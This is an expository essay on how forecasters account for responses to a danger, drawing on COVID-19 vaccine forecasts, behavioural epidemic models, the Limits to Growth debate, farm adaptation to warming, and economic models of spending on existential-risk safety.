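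It also helps to follow the danger step by step and ask who is working on each one. In an epidemic, some people try to prevent infection, others to detect cases and others to treat the sick. If the list has nothing under one of these steps, either nobody is working on it or the forecaster has not yet found the register that records the work.

### Asking the builders and the specialists

Records rarely show how likely a project is to succeed, and the people building the response tend to be too hopeful. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) measured this optimism in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*. They asked the scientists in charge of newly registered trials to estimate the chance that their own trial would reach three goals.

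| Goal | Investigators' average forecast | How often it happened | Rate in comparable trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive main result | 60% | 43% | 48% |
| Full recruitment of patients | 79% | 43% | 54% |
| Completion on time | 72% | 13% | 27% |

Only one in six investigators replied, so the exact gaps may not hold for others. But on recruitment and timing, those who replied did worse than someone who answered "50 percent" every time.

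The investigators had some ability to predict which of their own trials would succeed. Given one trial that succeeded and one that failed, the chance that the successful trial's investigator had given the higher probability of success was about three in four. They could hardly predict which trials would finish on time. A forecaster should therefore start from the success rate of similar projects and use the builders' opinions to adjust the estimate for each project. To estimate finishing dates, the forecaster should rely more on the builders' past record than on the dates they promise.

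Trial organisers have a harsher rule, known as Muench's Third Law. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* quotes the rule that the number of cases promised "must be divided by a factor of at least 10". This is too severe to apply generally, since 43 percent of the trials that Benjamin and colleagues followed recruited as many people as planned.

Specialists in a danger may know much less about the responses to it. The forecaster should therefore ask them which responses they have counted and what stage each has reached, correct anything out of date, and then ask for their estimate again. These specialists are usually the best people to ask what could make a response fail. McDonnell and colleagues gave their 16 vaccine experts the historical success rates first and asked them to adjust these, since people tend to be more accurate when they adjust a number than when they invent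 one.

Averaging the answers gives some further protection. McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu (2021), in *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing of a COVID-19 vaccine*, collected forecasts from scientists and from people with strong records on the forecasting site Metaculus. On the six questions that had answers by the time of writing, the scientists did better on approval dates and the practised forecasters did better on how well vaccines would work, but six questions are too few to show which group was better overall. The average of all the forecasts ranked in the top half on five of the six.

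### Three numbers for each response

For each response on the list, the forecaster estimates three numbers for the date that matters:

- the chance that it works and is ready for use by then
- the share of the problem it will cover by then, if it works
- the reduction in harm where people use it

Multiplying them gives the expected reduction. The share must be of the problem, which may differ greatly from the share of people. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, cite epidemiological models in which vaccinating the first 20 percent of a population, starting with the old, achieves more than 80 percent of the possible reduction in deaths.

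Suppose that officials facing an epidemic have three responses in progress, with these invented numbers:

| Response | Chance it works | Share covered | Reduction where used | Expected reduction | Risk left so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24% | 76% |
| Drug | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.5% | 66% |
| Ventilation | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 11.2% | 58% |

The *residual risk*, the risk that remains after counting the responses, is 0.76 × 0.865 × 0.888, or about 58 percent of the original. Subtracting all three reductions from 100 percent would give 51 percent, which is too low because the drug can't save people the vaccine has already kept from falling ill.

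The *Lives Saved Tool*, a program that health planners use to estimate deaths of mothers and children, avoids double counting in the same way. *Overview of the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)* (Walker, Tam and Friberg, 2013) gives an example in which 10,000 children a year die of diarrhoea. A vaccine that is 50 percent effective and reaches half the children reduces deaths to 7,500. A second measure, equally effective and equally widely used, then prevents a quarter of the remaining deaths, which leaves 5,625. The paper reports that the tool's estimates came close to the measured declines in three sets of field comparisons. The measures in those comparisons had known effects, so the tool could leave out the first number, the chance that a measure works at all.

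The 58 percent is an average over quite different outcomes. There is a 14 percent chance that all three responses work, which would leave only 28 percent of the risk, and a 6 percent chance that none does. An official who has to plan for the worst case needs those figures too.

Multiplying also assumes that people who benefit from one response are just as likely as anyone else to benefit from another. If two measures each cover half the population and halve the risk there, about 56 percent of the risk remains when the coverage overlaps at random. The figure is 62.5 percent if the same half gets both measures and 50 percent if each half gets a different one. This matters most where the same people get every measure and the rest get none, as when clinics reach only some families.

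### When one cause defeats several responses

Treating the chances of success as independent causes a larger error. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a war stops all three responses in the example. Then all of the risk remains in 30 percent of cases, and 58 percent of it remains in the other 70 percent. On average, about 71 percent of the risk remains (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 58).

This is correct only if the original chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 assumed no war. If they already allowed for one, the forecaster would be counting it twice. The forecaster can check this quickly, because a response with an 80 percent chance of working overall can't also face a 30 percent chance of a war that would certainly defeat it. If the estimates already included a 20 percent chance of war, the average residual risk would be 60 percent, hardly more than before, but the chance that nothing works would be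 20 percent instead of 6 percent.

Ahuja and colleagues built this kind of dependence into a model that they used to advise governments on buying COVID-19 vaccines. A vaccine succeeded in their model only if nothing went wrong at any of four levels:

P(success) = P(any vaccine is feasible) × P(the technology works) × P(the subtype works) × P(this candidate works)

In August 2020 they set the first factor at 0.9. They gave established technologies 0.8 and RNA vaccines, which no regulator had yet approved for people, 0.6. The subtype got 0.8, and a candidate in its final trials got 0.5. An RNA vaccine at that stage therefore had a chance of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 22 percent. (Success included making the vaccine in large amounts soon, so this is stricter than passing a trial.)

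If ten RNA vaccines of the same subtype were in final trials and each had an independent 22 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 91 percent. In the model it is only 43 percent, because all ten fail if the technology or the subtype fails. Adding one vaccine of an established type to a single RNA vaccine also gives 43 percent, so it helps as much as adding nine more RNA vaccines of the same subtype.

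### Success rates for new vaccines

Past success rates are the natural first estimate of the chance that a response works, but they vary widely with the kind of project and how far along it is. Pronker, Weenen and colleagues (2013), in *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified*, followed vaccine projects from 1998 to 2009. A vaccine entering laboratory and animal testing had about a 6 percent chance of reaching the market, and took 10.7 years on average. *From Bench to the Clinic* cites an analysis in which about a third of the vaccines that entered human trials reached the public.

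Vaccines against difficult diseases have much lower success rates. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* puts vaccines against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in a separate class because existing technologies had not produced suitable ones. In its model they have a 5 percent chance of passing the second of the three phases of human trials and a 40 percent chance of passing the third, or 2 percent for both. For other complex vaccines the rates are 22 and 64 percent, or 14 percent for both. A forecaster who puts a vaccine in the wrong class can, from that mistake alone, misjudge its chance of passing both phases by a factor of seven.

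COVID-19 looked like one of the easier cases. Most people recovered and seemed to develop some immunity, and researchers had worked on related viruses. The experts McDonnell and colleagues interviewed rated its difficulty 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

When many projects pursue the same goal, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of projects and p the chance of each. The part in brackets is the chance that one project fails, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all of them do. With 80 vaccines at 10 percent each, the chance of at least one success is 99.98 percent. At 6 percent each, it is still over 99 percent.

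The formula has two weaknesses here. It assumes that candidates succeed or fail independently, whereas the model used by Ahuja and colleagues would never put the chance of at least one success above 90 percent, however many candidates there were. The formula also doesn't estimate when a success will come. Vladimir Shnaydman and Jack Scannell simulated about 80 candidates in *COVID-19 Vaccines* (Applied Clinical Trials, 23 April 2020), giving each roughly a 10 percent chance and assuming much faster trials than usual. In about 40 percent of their runs, no vaccine won approval within 18 months, though at least one success within two years was very likely. They noted that treating the candidates as independent had made the risk look smaller than it was.

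### What forecasters expected in 2020, and what happened

Shnaydman and Scannell quoted experts from the spring of 2020, some of whom were confident of a usable vaccine by late 2020, while others thought 2022 or 2023 optimistic. Later that year, several groups collected forecasts more systematically. Carnegie Mellon University's *McGill-CMU Study* (2020) reports a late-June survey of 28 vaccine experts, who gave their best guess and the soonest date they thought possible. McAndrew and colleagues ran monthly surveys from June to September, and McDonnell and colleagues published their simulation in October.

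| Forecast | Event | Middle or best estimate | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carnegie Mellon University, June | Results from a large trial | March 2021 (soonest: December 2020) | November 2020 |
| Carnegie Mellon University, June | Vaccine for people at highest risk | March or April 2021 (soonest: February 2021) | December 2020 |
| Carnegie Mellon University, June | Vaccine for the general public | September or October 2021 (soonest: June 2021) | April 2021 |
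| McAndrew and colleagues, June | Approval in the US or EU | May 2021 | December 2020 |
| McAndrew and colleagues, September | US emergency authorisation | January 2021 | December 2020 |
| McDonnell and colleagues, October | Full or conditional approval | End of April 2021 | December 2020 |

All three events happened before the average "soonest" date in the Carnegie Mellon survey. McDonnell and colleagues put the chance of approval by the end of 2020 at less than 2 percent, and in their optimistic scenario the chance did not reach 50 percent until January 2021. Their forecast did not count emergency authorisation, but it did count conditional approval, which the European Union gave the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 21 December 2020.

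These forecasters had the vaccines on their list and thought they would probably succeed, but expected them too late. Historically, the testing phases took more than nine years for even a simple vaccine. The experts whom McDonnell and colleagues interviewed estimated phases that add up to about 27 months, including approval. Developers needed only 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. They ran phases side by side, and the virus was so widespread that trials quickly collected enough cases to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

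The forecasters also underestimated how well the vaccines would work. In August, McAndrew's group expected that a vaccine with emergency authorisation would prevent about 50 percent of cases. In November, the Center for Global Development's *Launching an Interactive Webtool to Analyse the COVID-19 Vaccine Portfolio* reported that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines had both exceeded 90 percent efficacy. Both were RNA vaccines, which forecasters had rated lower because they had no track record. That was reasonable, since an outcome with a 22 percent chance sometimes happens, and a third RNA vaccine, from the German company CureVac, did much worse in 2021.

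American officials' estimate of early 2021 for a COVID-19 vaccine proved more accurate than the view of most independent experts, who thought it too hopeful. A forecaster who discounted the officials' estimate on the basis of Benjamin and colleagues' results would have made a worse forecast. Ordinary trials run late because money is short, patients are hard to find and each stage waits for the one before, but those conditions did not hold for the leading COVID-19 vaccines. Before applying a correction based on past errors, a forecaster should check whether the causes of those errors are still present.

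All the forecasts in the table concern essentially one event, so they do not show that experts generally underestimate vaccines. In 1984, confidence that an AIDS vaccine would arrive soon led to the opposite error.

### From approval to use

The *adoption lag* is the time between when a response first exists and when it is used widely enough to matter. A vaccine, for example, helps nobody until people receive it. To account for this lag, the Carnegie Mellon survey had separate questions about people at high risk and the general public, and the two answers were about six months apart.

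McDonnell and colleagues went further and modelled production, using a CEPI survey in which 113 manufacturers, about a third of those asked, reported their spare capacity. The researchers expected the world to have enough doses for its 50 million medical staff in late 2021 or early 2022, and enough for everybody in September 2023. We can turn their results into the three numbers for the end of September 2021.

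| | Forecast in October 2020 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an approved vaccine | about 77% | several approved |
| Share of the world's people covered | under 1% | about 45% had at least one dose |
| Reduction among those vaccinated | about 61% | over 90% in the best early trials |

The forecast was too low on all three, but the error in coverage was far larger than the other two. In the autumn of 2020, refining the estimate of coverage would have improved the forecast more than refining the odds of a successful trial. Manufacturers had made millions of doses before approval, at the risk of having to throw them away. McDonnell and colleagues had assumed that factories would begin preparing early, but they still greatly overestimated the wait.

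People who treat a vaccine's approval as the end of the problem make the opposite mistake. Nine months after the first approvals, fewer than 8 percent of Africans had been vaccinated. Someone who applied the worldwide figure to Africa would have overestimated coverage there more than fivefold. This error is easy to spot in a written forecast, because the forecast gives a coverage figure without a date or place, or assumes coverage reaches its final level on the day of approval.

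### Other ways the estimate goes wrong

Some forecasters assume that every announced project will deliver. Of the 235 vaccines on McDonnell and colleagues' list, 178 belonged to small firms or universities without much outside money. In their simulation, each of these had on average a 0.3 percent chance of approval by September 2023, so all 178 together could be expected to produce about half an approved vaccine. The ten best-funded candidates could be expected to produce nearly two. A forecaster is making this mistake if many entries on the list have no budget, delivery date or responsible person. Another test is to compare what the builders promised to have finished by today with what exists.

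Forecasters can easily count one response twice when funders, developers and governments each publish their own lists. In September 2020 the American programme Operation Warp Speed was backing six vaccines and CEPI had manufacturing agreements for five. Two vaccines were on both lists, so the total was nine. McDonnell and colleagues gave the two portfolios a 79 and a 67 percent chance of at least one success. Treating the portfolios as separate would give a combined chance of 93 percent, which is too high because they share two vaccines. Forecasters can spot double counting when the same factory or team appears under two names, or when the claimed reductions add up to more than the whole problem.

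Forecasters can also wrongly assume that a response that worked recently will keep working. In August 2020, Ahuja and colleagues assumed that treatments, contact tracing and other measures would have removed half the pandemic's harm by the time a vaccine arrived. This seemed plausible because many places had brought infections down by July, but by December infections were at a record high. The assumption, which the researchers later called too optimistic, made early vaccines look less valuable than they were. An estimate is suspect if it relies on a few good months and doesn't allow for people growing tired of the effort.

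The last problem is an adversary who adapts. Suppose a defence covers half the possible targets and stops 80 percent of attacks on them, for an expected reduction of 40 percent. If half the attackers it stops go on to succeed against an unprotected target, the reduction is only 20 percent. When this happens, harm falls where the defence is in use and rises just outside it. Pilot projects can easily miss this effect, because attackers have little reason to adapt to a defence that few people use.

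Even a virus can adapt to a response, through natural selection. In 2020 the experts on COVID-19 vaccines thought the virus's low mutation rate made vaccine resistance less likely. In late 2021 the Omicron variant spread widely among vaccinated people, although the vaccines still protected well against severe illness. A forecaster should therefore estimate the reduction both for when people first use the response and for after the adversary has had time to adjust, then use the estimate that fits the date of the forecast.

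## Building responses into a forecasting model

A forecaster can estimate a vaccine programme's chance of success, coverage and effect once and keep those estimates fixed. That doesn't work for a response that grows with the danger. People stay at home more as deaths rise and go out again as deaths fall, so forecasting how careful they will be in March requires a forecast of deaths in March. The solution is for the model to calculate both together. An *endogenous response* is one that a model calculates from the level of danger, instead of leaving it out or fixing it in advance.

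### Technology in *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at MIT published *The Limits to Growth*. Their computer model, World3, simulated the world's population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. In the run based on historical patterns continuing, resources ran short, industry collapsed, and population fell some time before 2100.

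World3 included some responses. Birth rates fell as incomes rose, and investment moved into farming when food was scarce. But shortages in the model did not lead to new technology. The modellers either held technology fixed or improved it in a single step, for instance by cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter from 1975 onwards. Even when they combined several such steps, growth ended before 2100.

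A group at the University of Sussex replied in Cole and colleagues' *Models of Doom* (1973). When they let technology keep improving by a small percentage every year, the collapse moved further and further into the future. They concluded, as *Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation* (2025) puts it, that enough progress could overcome natural limits or at least keep delaying them. Economists had a related complaint. Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate*, written about four years after the book, criticised the model for leaving out prices, which encourage people to save or replace whatever is scarce, and for leaving out technologies that were already known.

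Arithmetic shows why the two groups got different results. The standard run of World3 assumed enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Suppose output grows by 2.5 percent a year.

| Resources used per unit of output | Years until they run out |
| --- | --- |
| No change | about 80 |
| Fall once, by three quarters | about 130 |
| Fall by 2 percent a year | about 165 |
| Fall by 3 percent a year | never |

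In the last case total use shrinks slightly every year, and the stock is large enough to cover it forever. A difference of one percentage point in the assumed rate of improvement therefore determines whether the resources ever run out, and neither group could measure what that rate would be over the next hundred years.

*Models of Doom* included a reply by the MIT modellers, who still maintained that new technology costs money, takes time and has side effects. This was a fair objection to the Sussex runs, in which progress cost almost nothing. In their 2004 edition, the modellers let technologies improve by up to 4 percent a year in response to shortages or pollution, with a delay of about twenty years and a cost in capital. When they switched on all of these technologies together, the collapse disappeared, although the costs eventually lowered living standards. With an endogenous response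 in the model, critics and modellers could at least argue about its speed, delay and cost, for which there is some historical evidence.

### An epidemic that people react to

Epidemics are the best place to study endogenous responses because they move fast and produce daily figures. The standard infection model divides people into those who can still catch the disease, those who are infectious, and those who have recovered or died. Its main number is R0, the number of people one infectious person infects when nobody is immune. As immunity spreads, the actual number, R, falls to R0 times the share of people who can still catch the disease.

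With an R0 of 2.5, the epidemic begins to shrink once 60 percent of people are immune. So many are infectious by then that about 89 percent are eventually infected. This assumes that people meet as many others at the height of the epidemic as they did before it.

The simplest way to add a response is to let contact fall as deaths rise:

R = R0 × exp(−k × d)

Here d is the number of daily deaths per million people, and k measures how strongly people react. If k is 0.1, each extra daily death per million cuts R by about 10 percent. With an R0 of 2.5 and hardly anyone immune yet, the formula gives:

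| Daily deaths per million | R |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 9.2 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.34 |

Spread stalls when R equals 1, which happens when k × d equals the natural logarithm of R0:

d = ln(R0) / k = 0.916 / 0.1 = 9.2

Daily deaths settle near 9.2 per million because people are careful enough to shrink the epidemic when deaths are higher and relaxed enough to let it grow when deaths are lower. If people react twice as strongly, deaths will settle at half that level.

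In a May 2020 blog post, *An SIR model with behavior*, the economist John Cochrane added people's reactions to infections to a standard epidemic model. Without those reactions, the model predicted that nearly everyone would be infected and the epidemic would end in about two months, which had not happened anywhere. With them, the reproduction number R settled at 1 however strongly people reacted. A response five times as strong gave the same path at a much lower level of infections.

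The lower peak also means a longer epidemic. If one infection in 200 is fatal, 9.2 deaths per million people a day correspond to about 1,830 new infections per million a day. At that rate, the virus would take at least nine months to infect half the population.

People usually react late, because deaths follow infections by weeks and officials take time to report them. Suppose the disease spreads in rounds, with k still at 0.1 and no immunity. In one version, people react to deaths in the current round, and in the other, to deaths in the previous round.

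| Round | Daily deaths per million, immediate reaction | Daily deaths per million, reaction one round late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 12.7 |
| 12 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 14 | 9.2 | 6.3 |

Because people react late, deaths climb well past 9.2 before fear makes people cautious. They stay cautious after the danger has passed, then relax too much and set off a second wave. The waves slowly shrink, and deaths settle towards 9.2. If people react two rounds late, deaths peak at 36 in the first wave, then fall below 0.1 before rising again. A forecaster should not extrapolate either the rise or the fall in deaths in such an epidemic.

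### Fear and legal orders

The formula doesn't distinguish between people who stay at home out of fear and people who stay at home because the law requires it. A forecaster needs to know which matters more, since someone who thinks stay-at-home orders caused the whole drop in contact will expect contact to jump on the day the orders end.

In 2020, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records of visits to American businesses to measure the effect of stay-at-home orders. They compared businesses on either side of county borders within the same commuting area, where only one county had an order in force at the time. Visits fell by about 60 percentage points overall. According to NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*, the researchers attributed only 7 of those points to legal restrictions. Visits began to fall before the orders took effect.

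Ending the orders had a similarly small effect. Chicago Booth reports that activity fell by about 8 percent when governments imposed an order and rose by about 5 percent when they repealed it. Goolsbee and Syverson later added data from two further periods. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Research Update Drivers of Economic Decline* gives an effect of 8.9 percent for later restrictions, against 7.7 percent for the spring orders. Consumers reacted mostly to recent deaths in the summer and more to total deaths later, so the variable that people respond to can change.

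The border comparison may understate the effect of government somewhat. People in a county without an order still heard that the next county had one, and some of them probably stayed at home for that reason. Visits to shops are also weak evidence about factories. Syverson warned against concluding that lockdowns are useless, and Cochrane noted that people weigh their own risk of infection but not the risk of passing it on. But a model in which people respond only to legal orders would have left out most of the change in behavior.

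### COVID-19 with the response on and off

In *Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics* (2021), the economist Andrew Atkeson ran the same model of the American COVID-19 epidemic with and without a behavioural response. Without the response, modelled deaths peaked at over 30,000 a day and the epidemic ended in the autumn of 2020. Actual daily deaths never reached 10,000. With the response, the model matched the first year of deaths well, and the epidemic lasted about two and a half years in the model if there were no vaccines.

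Total deaths changed much less, from 1.5 million to 1.27 million. A response that depends on fear cannot end an epidemic, because people relax as deaths fall, and the virus returns until enough of them are immune. The response can still avoid some deaths by preventing the overshoot, which in the earlier example raised the immune share from 60 percent to 89 percent.

Atkeson then added a two-year programme of measures such as masks and contact tracing, and a vaccination campaign starting in January 2021.

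| Run of the model, with the behavioural response on | Total US deaths |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 1.27 million |
| Two-year programme | 1.27 million |
| Vaccine | 672,000 |
| Two-year programme and vaccine | 292,000 |

The programme by itself only postponed deaths. Combined with a vaccine, it more than halved them, because it kept more people from catching the virus before they could be vaccinated. Multiplying the separate effects would miss this. The programme alone leaves 100 percent of the deaths and the vaccine alone leaves 53 percent, which gives 53 percent for the pair, but the model gives 23 percent. When one response gives another time to work, the forecaster has to simulate them together.

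A good response term doesn't protect a forecast from errors elsewhere in the model. Atkeson's forecast of 672,000 American deaths was too low, and more than 1.1 million had died by 2023 as new variants arrived and immunity faded. Atkeson had assumed that the vaccine would stop both illness and transmission for good, and called this optimistic. In another run of the model, in which immunity lasted 18 months on average, deaths continued at more than 100,000 a year.

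Later estimates confirm that the two responses depended on each other. In *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on U.S. Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, Atkeson estimated that about 1.91 million people would have died without vaccines, but that the vaccines would have come too late to save many lives if people had stopped taking precautions. Atkeson and Kissler (2024), in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, estimated that precautions and vaccines together saved close to 800,000 lives. They also noted that the size and length of the behavioural response were surprising, given what people did in past influenza pandemics. So even a forecaster who had included the right formula in February 2020 would have needed luck to choose the right k.

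Few forecasters included such a term even later. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* found that only 15 of 67 models submitted to a European forecasting hub explicitly included behaviour. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that several models based on transmission greatly overestimated future transmission, even within four weeks. The reviewers thought this was probably because people and governments had reacted. Many of the other models they examined were unbiased or predicted too few deaths.

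### Farmers who adapt, up to a point

Researchers who study climate and farming have had a similar argument since the 1990s. Early crop models simulated higher temperatures as if farmers still planted the same crop in the same way. In 1994 Robert Mendelsohn, William Nordhaus and Daigee Shaw criticised this as the "dumb farmer" scenario, because a real farmer would change the planting date, the variety or the crop, or use the land for something else.

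"The Impact of Global Warming on Agriculture: A Ricardian Analysis" (1994) compared the value of farmland in nearly 3,000 American counties with different climates. Land values reflect whatever farmers have found most profitable in each place, so the comparison includes their adaptations without anyone having to list them. This method produced much lower estimates of damage from warming than crop models did, and in one version it showed a small gain.

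This approach assumes that a county that warms will come to resemble one that is already warm, and it ignores the cost of the transition. Wolfram Schlenker, Michael Hanemann and Anthony Fisher objected in 2005 that many hot counties depend on subsidised irrigation water, which a newly hot county may not get. They found clear losses in counties that rely on rain.

In a much larger study, *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, Hultgren, Carleton, Delgado and colleagues (2025) have since measured how much farmers adapt. They used records of six staple crops from 12,658 regions, which are in 55 countries according to Stanford's *Climate change cuts global crop yields even when farmers adapt*. They let the estimated damage from heat vary with a region's usual climate and income. If places accustomed to heat lose less in a hot year, the difference indicates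 how much adaptation to expect as other places warm.

Hultgren and colleagues estimated that each degree of global warming reduces food production by 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4 percent of recommended consumption. If emissions stay high, they expect adaptation and rising incomes to offset 23 percent of the losses in 2050 and 34 percent by the end of the century. With moderate emissions, they expect 6 and 12 percent of the losses to be offset.

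In the high-emissions case, yields at the end of the century would be about 24 percent lower than without climate change, even after adaptation, which implies a loss of roughly 36 percent if farmers did not adapt. A forecaster who ignored adaptation would therefore overstate the damage by half, while one who assumed it would offset all the damage would miss the 24 percent loss. Substantial losses remain for every staple except rice. The largest are in today's breadbaskets, where the climate is so favourable that farmers have had little reason to prepare for heat.

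The estimate covers only the kinds of adaptation that farmers have already shown, so it can't include a crop that nobody has bred yet. Hultgren and colleagues present the remaining losses as a measure of how much innovation, new cropland or further adaptation the world might need. They measure those losses against a world that doesn't warm, so yields could still rise overall. Innovations can have large effects, as the high-yielding varieties of the Green Revolution did, but another may not arrive in time.

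### Safety spending that grows with wealth

Economists have used the same approach for *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. In their models, the response is spending and research on safety, which increase as people become richer or the danger grows.

Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), assumed that a society divides its workers and researchers between ordinary consumption and safety. The chance of catastrophe each year depends on both:

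annual risk = c × C^ε / H^β

C is consumption, H is safety work, and c is a constant. Epsilon (ε) measures how fast risk grows with the size of the economy, and beta (β) measures how well safety work reduces it. As people grow richer, they get less from each extra dollar of consumption and have more to lose if they die, so they choose to spend a larger share on safety.

With moderate values for these quantities, risk first rises and then falls. Aschenbrenner called the dangerous middle period a "time of perils", when a society is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for sufficient safety. Faster growth raises risk at first, but it shortens this period and improves the chance of long-run survival.

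The result depends mainly on how ε compares with β. If ε is 1 and β is 0.5, doubling both consumption and safety work raises risk by 41 percent. When consumption doubles, safety work must quadruple to keep risk level and grow sixteenfold to halve it. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that if the economy's size adds strongly to risk and research brings rapidly diminishing returns, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable however much is spent on safety.

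Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since revised the argument. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), stagnation isn't safe if a dangerous technology already exists, though earlier studies treated it as perfectly safe. Technological growth can lower risk by bringing safety inventions sooner and by making people willing to pay more for safety. The growth rate that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

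Suppose a society that stops growing faces a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe every year. If it grows instead, the risk is 1 percent a year for 30 years and then halves every 20 years. The growing society has about a 45 percent chance of ever suffering a catastrophe. The stagnant society's cumulative risk passes 45 percent after about 120 years and keeps rising. Growth is safer in the long run only because its annual risk is assumed to decline. If that risk stayed at 1 percent, growth would be the worse choice over any period.

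That decline depends on someone choosing safety on behalf of everyone. Commenters on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that rivalry can drive countries to spend on weapons and dangerous technology however rich they are, because each fears defeat if it holds back. This is a serious gap in the model as a forecast, since rich rival countries might value survival as highly as Aschenbrenner assumed and still spend too little on safety.

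*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that amount would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year.

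Jones also built a fuller model, in which people choose how much to spend now to lower the chance of catastrophe. In most of its scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was worthwhile, even if people placed no value on future generations. The result depends heavily on how much the spending lowers the risk. With GDP at about $85,000 a person, 1 percent a year for twenty years comes to $17,000 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, this is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.17 percentage points. If it lowers the risk by less than that, a high overall risk doesn't justify the spending.

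In an earlier model, Jones examined the reverse question of how much existential risk people should accept in return for much faster growth. The forum essay *The AI Dilemma* explains this model for non-economists. In the model, the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, so people who would gain little from being ten times richer should accept very little risk.

Jones calculated how much people should spend, so a forecaster who uses that amount to predict what they will spend is assuming that governments will act on the calculation. The pandemic is some evidence that people do pay heavily to avoid death, but they could see the deaths in the news every day. With extinction, there would be no earlier case to react to. The response would have to come from warnings, smaller accidents or general caution, and nobody has the data to estimate how strong it would be.

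### Fitting and testing a response term

Where data are available, forecasters first decide what people react to and when they find out about it. Atkeson's *Online Appendix for “Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics”* (2021) uses reported deaths, with an average delay of 30 days, or about six rounds of infection. The delay turned out to be essential because, as Clement (2021) explains in *Fatigue, seasons, and variants*, Atkeson's model had produced waves that were far too large without a response and far too small with an instant one.

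The next step is to set the strength of the response. Atkeson chose it by trial and error to match the first six months of American deaths, and the result is equivalent to a k of 0.25. With a winter R0 of 3, the epidemic stops growing at 4.4 daily deaths per million, or about 1,450 a day in a country of 330 million. That fits 2020 until the autumn, but the following winter's peak was more than twice as high.

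To reproduce that peak, Atkeson assumed that Americans had tired of precautions and, late in the year, cut k to 37.5 percent of its earlier value. This raises the stalling level to about 2.7 times what it was. "Pandemic fatigue" is plausible, but Clement notes that phone data did not show the change in activity that the model implied. Atkeson conceded that another force might explain the winter wave just as well. The model also failed to fit several other places Atkeson tried.

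A good fit to past data can't settle such questions, because different responses can produce the same data. Deaths level off at 9.2 per million whether R0 is 2.5 and k is 0.1 or R0 is 4 and k is 0.151. If half the population then becomes immune, the first pair of values predicts a new plateau of 2.2 per million and the second predicts 4.6, about twice as high.

Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani found this problem in real data in *Comparative Evaluation of Behavioral-Epidemic Models Using COVID-19 Data*. They fitted three models of behaviour to the first wave of deaths in nine places. One used phone data on people's movements, one put cautious people in a separate group, and one lowered transmission as reported deaths rose. All three broadly reproduced the deaths. In London they roughly agreed on R0, with estimates from 2.4 to 2.8, but in Santiago the estimates were 4.20, 1.87 and 1.77.

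Leaving the response out of a model can distort its other estimates. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted models with and without behaviour to the first wave in 20 American states and districts. The models without it underestimated R0 everywhere, because they could account for the effect of people's caution only with a less contagious virus. They also overestimated how many people would eventually be infected. In such a model only immunity can end a wave, so a fall in deaths implies that a great many people have already caught the disease.

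The most useful test is to forecast data the model has not seen, both with and without the response term. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, did this for COVID-19 deaths in American states and territories. They built a very simple model with a behavioural response, refitted it to the data available on each of 46 dates, and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. They compared it with 61 models whose forecasts the CDC had collected. Their model ranked second for forecasts more than five weeks ahead, but without the response term it did worse than most of the others.

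Rahmandad and colleagues built their model after the event and acknowledged that hindsight may have helped them. The comparison between their own two versions is more convincing, since both had the same advantage. They also found that many professional models did worse than a rule that repeated the latest number of deaths. That rule does so well because people's reactions keep pulling R back towards 1, where deaths stay level. A forecaster should therefore check that a complicated response term forecasts better than assuming no change before trusting it.

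A forecaster who can adjust the response term freely can use it to justify any forecast. Setting k to 0.92 makes deaths settle at 1 per million, and setting it to 0.018 makes them settle at 50. If k may also change every month, the model will fit any history perfectly but give no basis for predicting next month. World3 had the same problem with technical progress, where a rate of 2 or 3 percent a year determined whether resources ran out.

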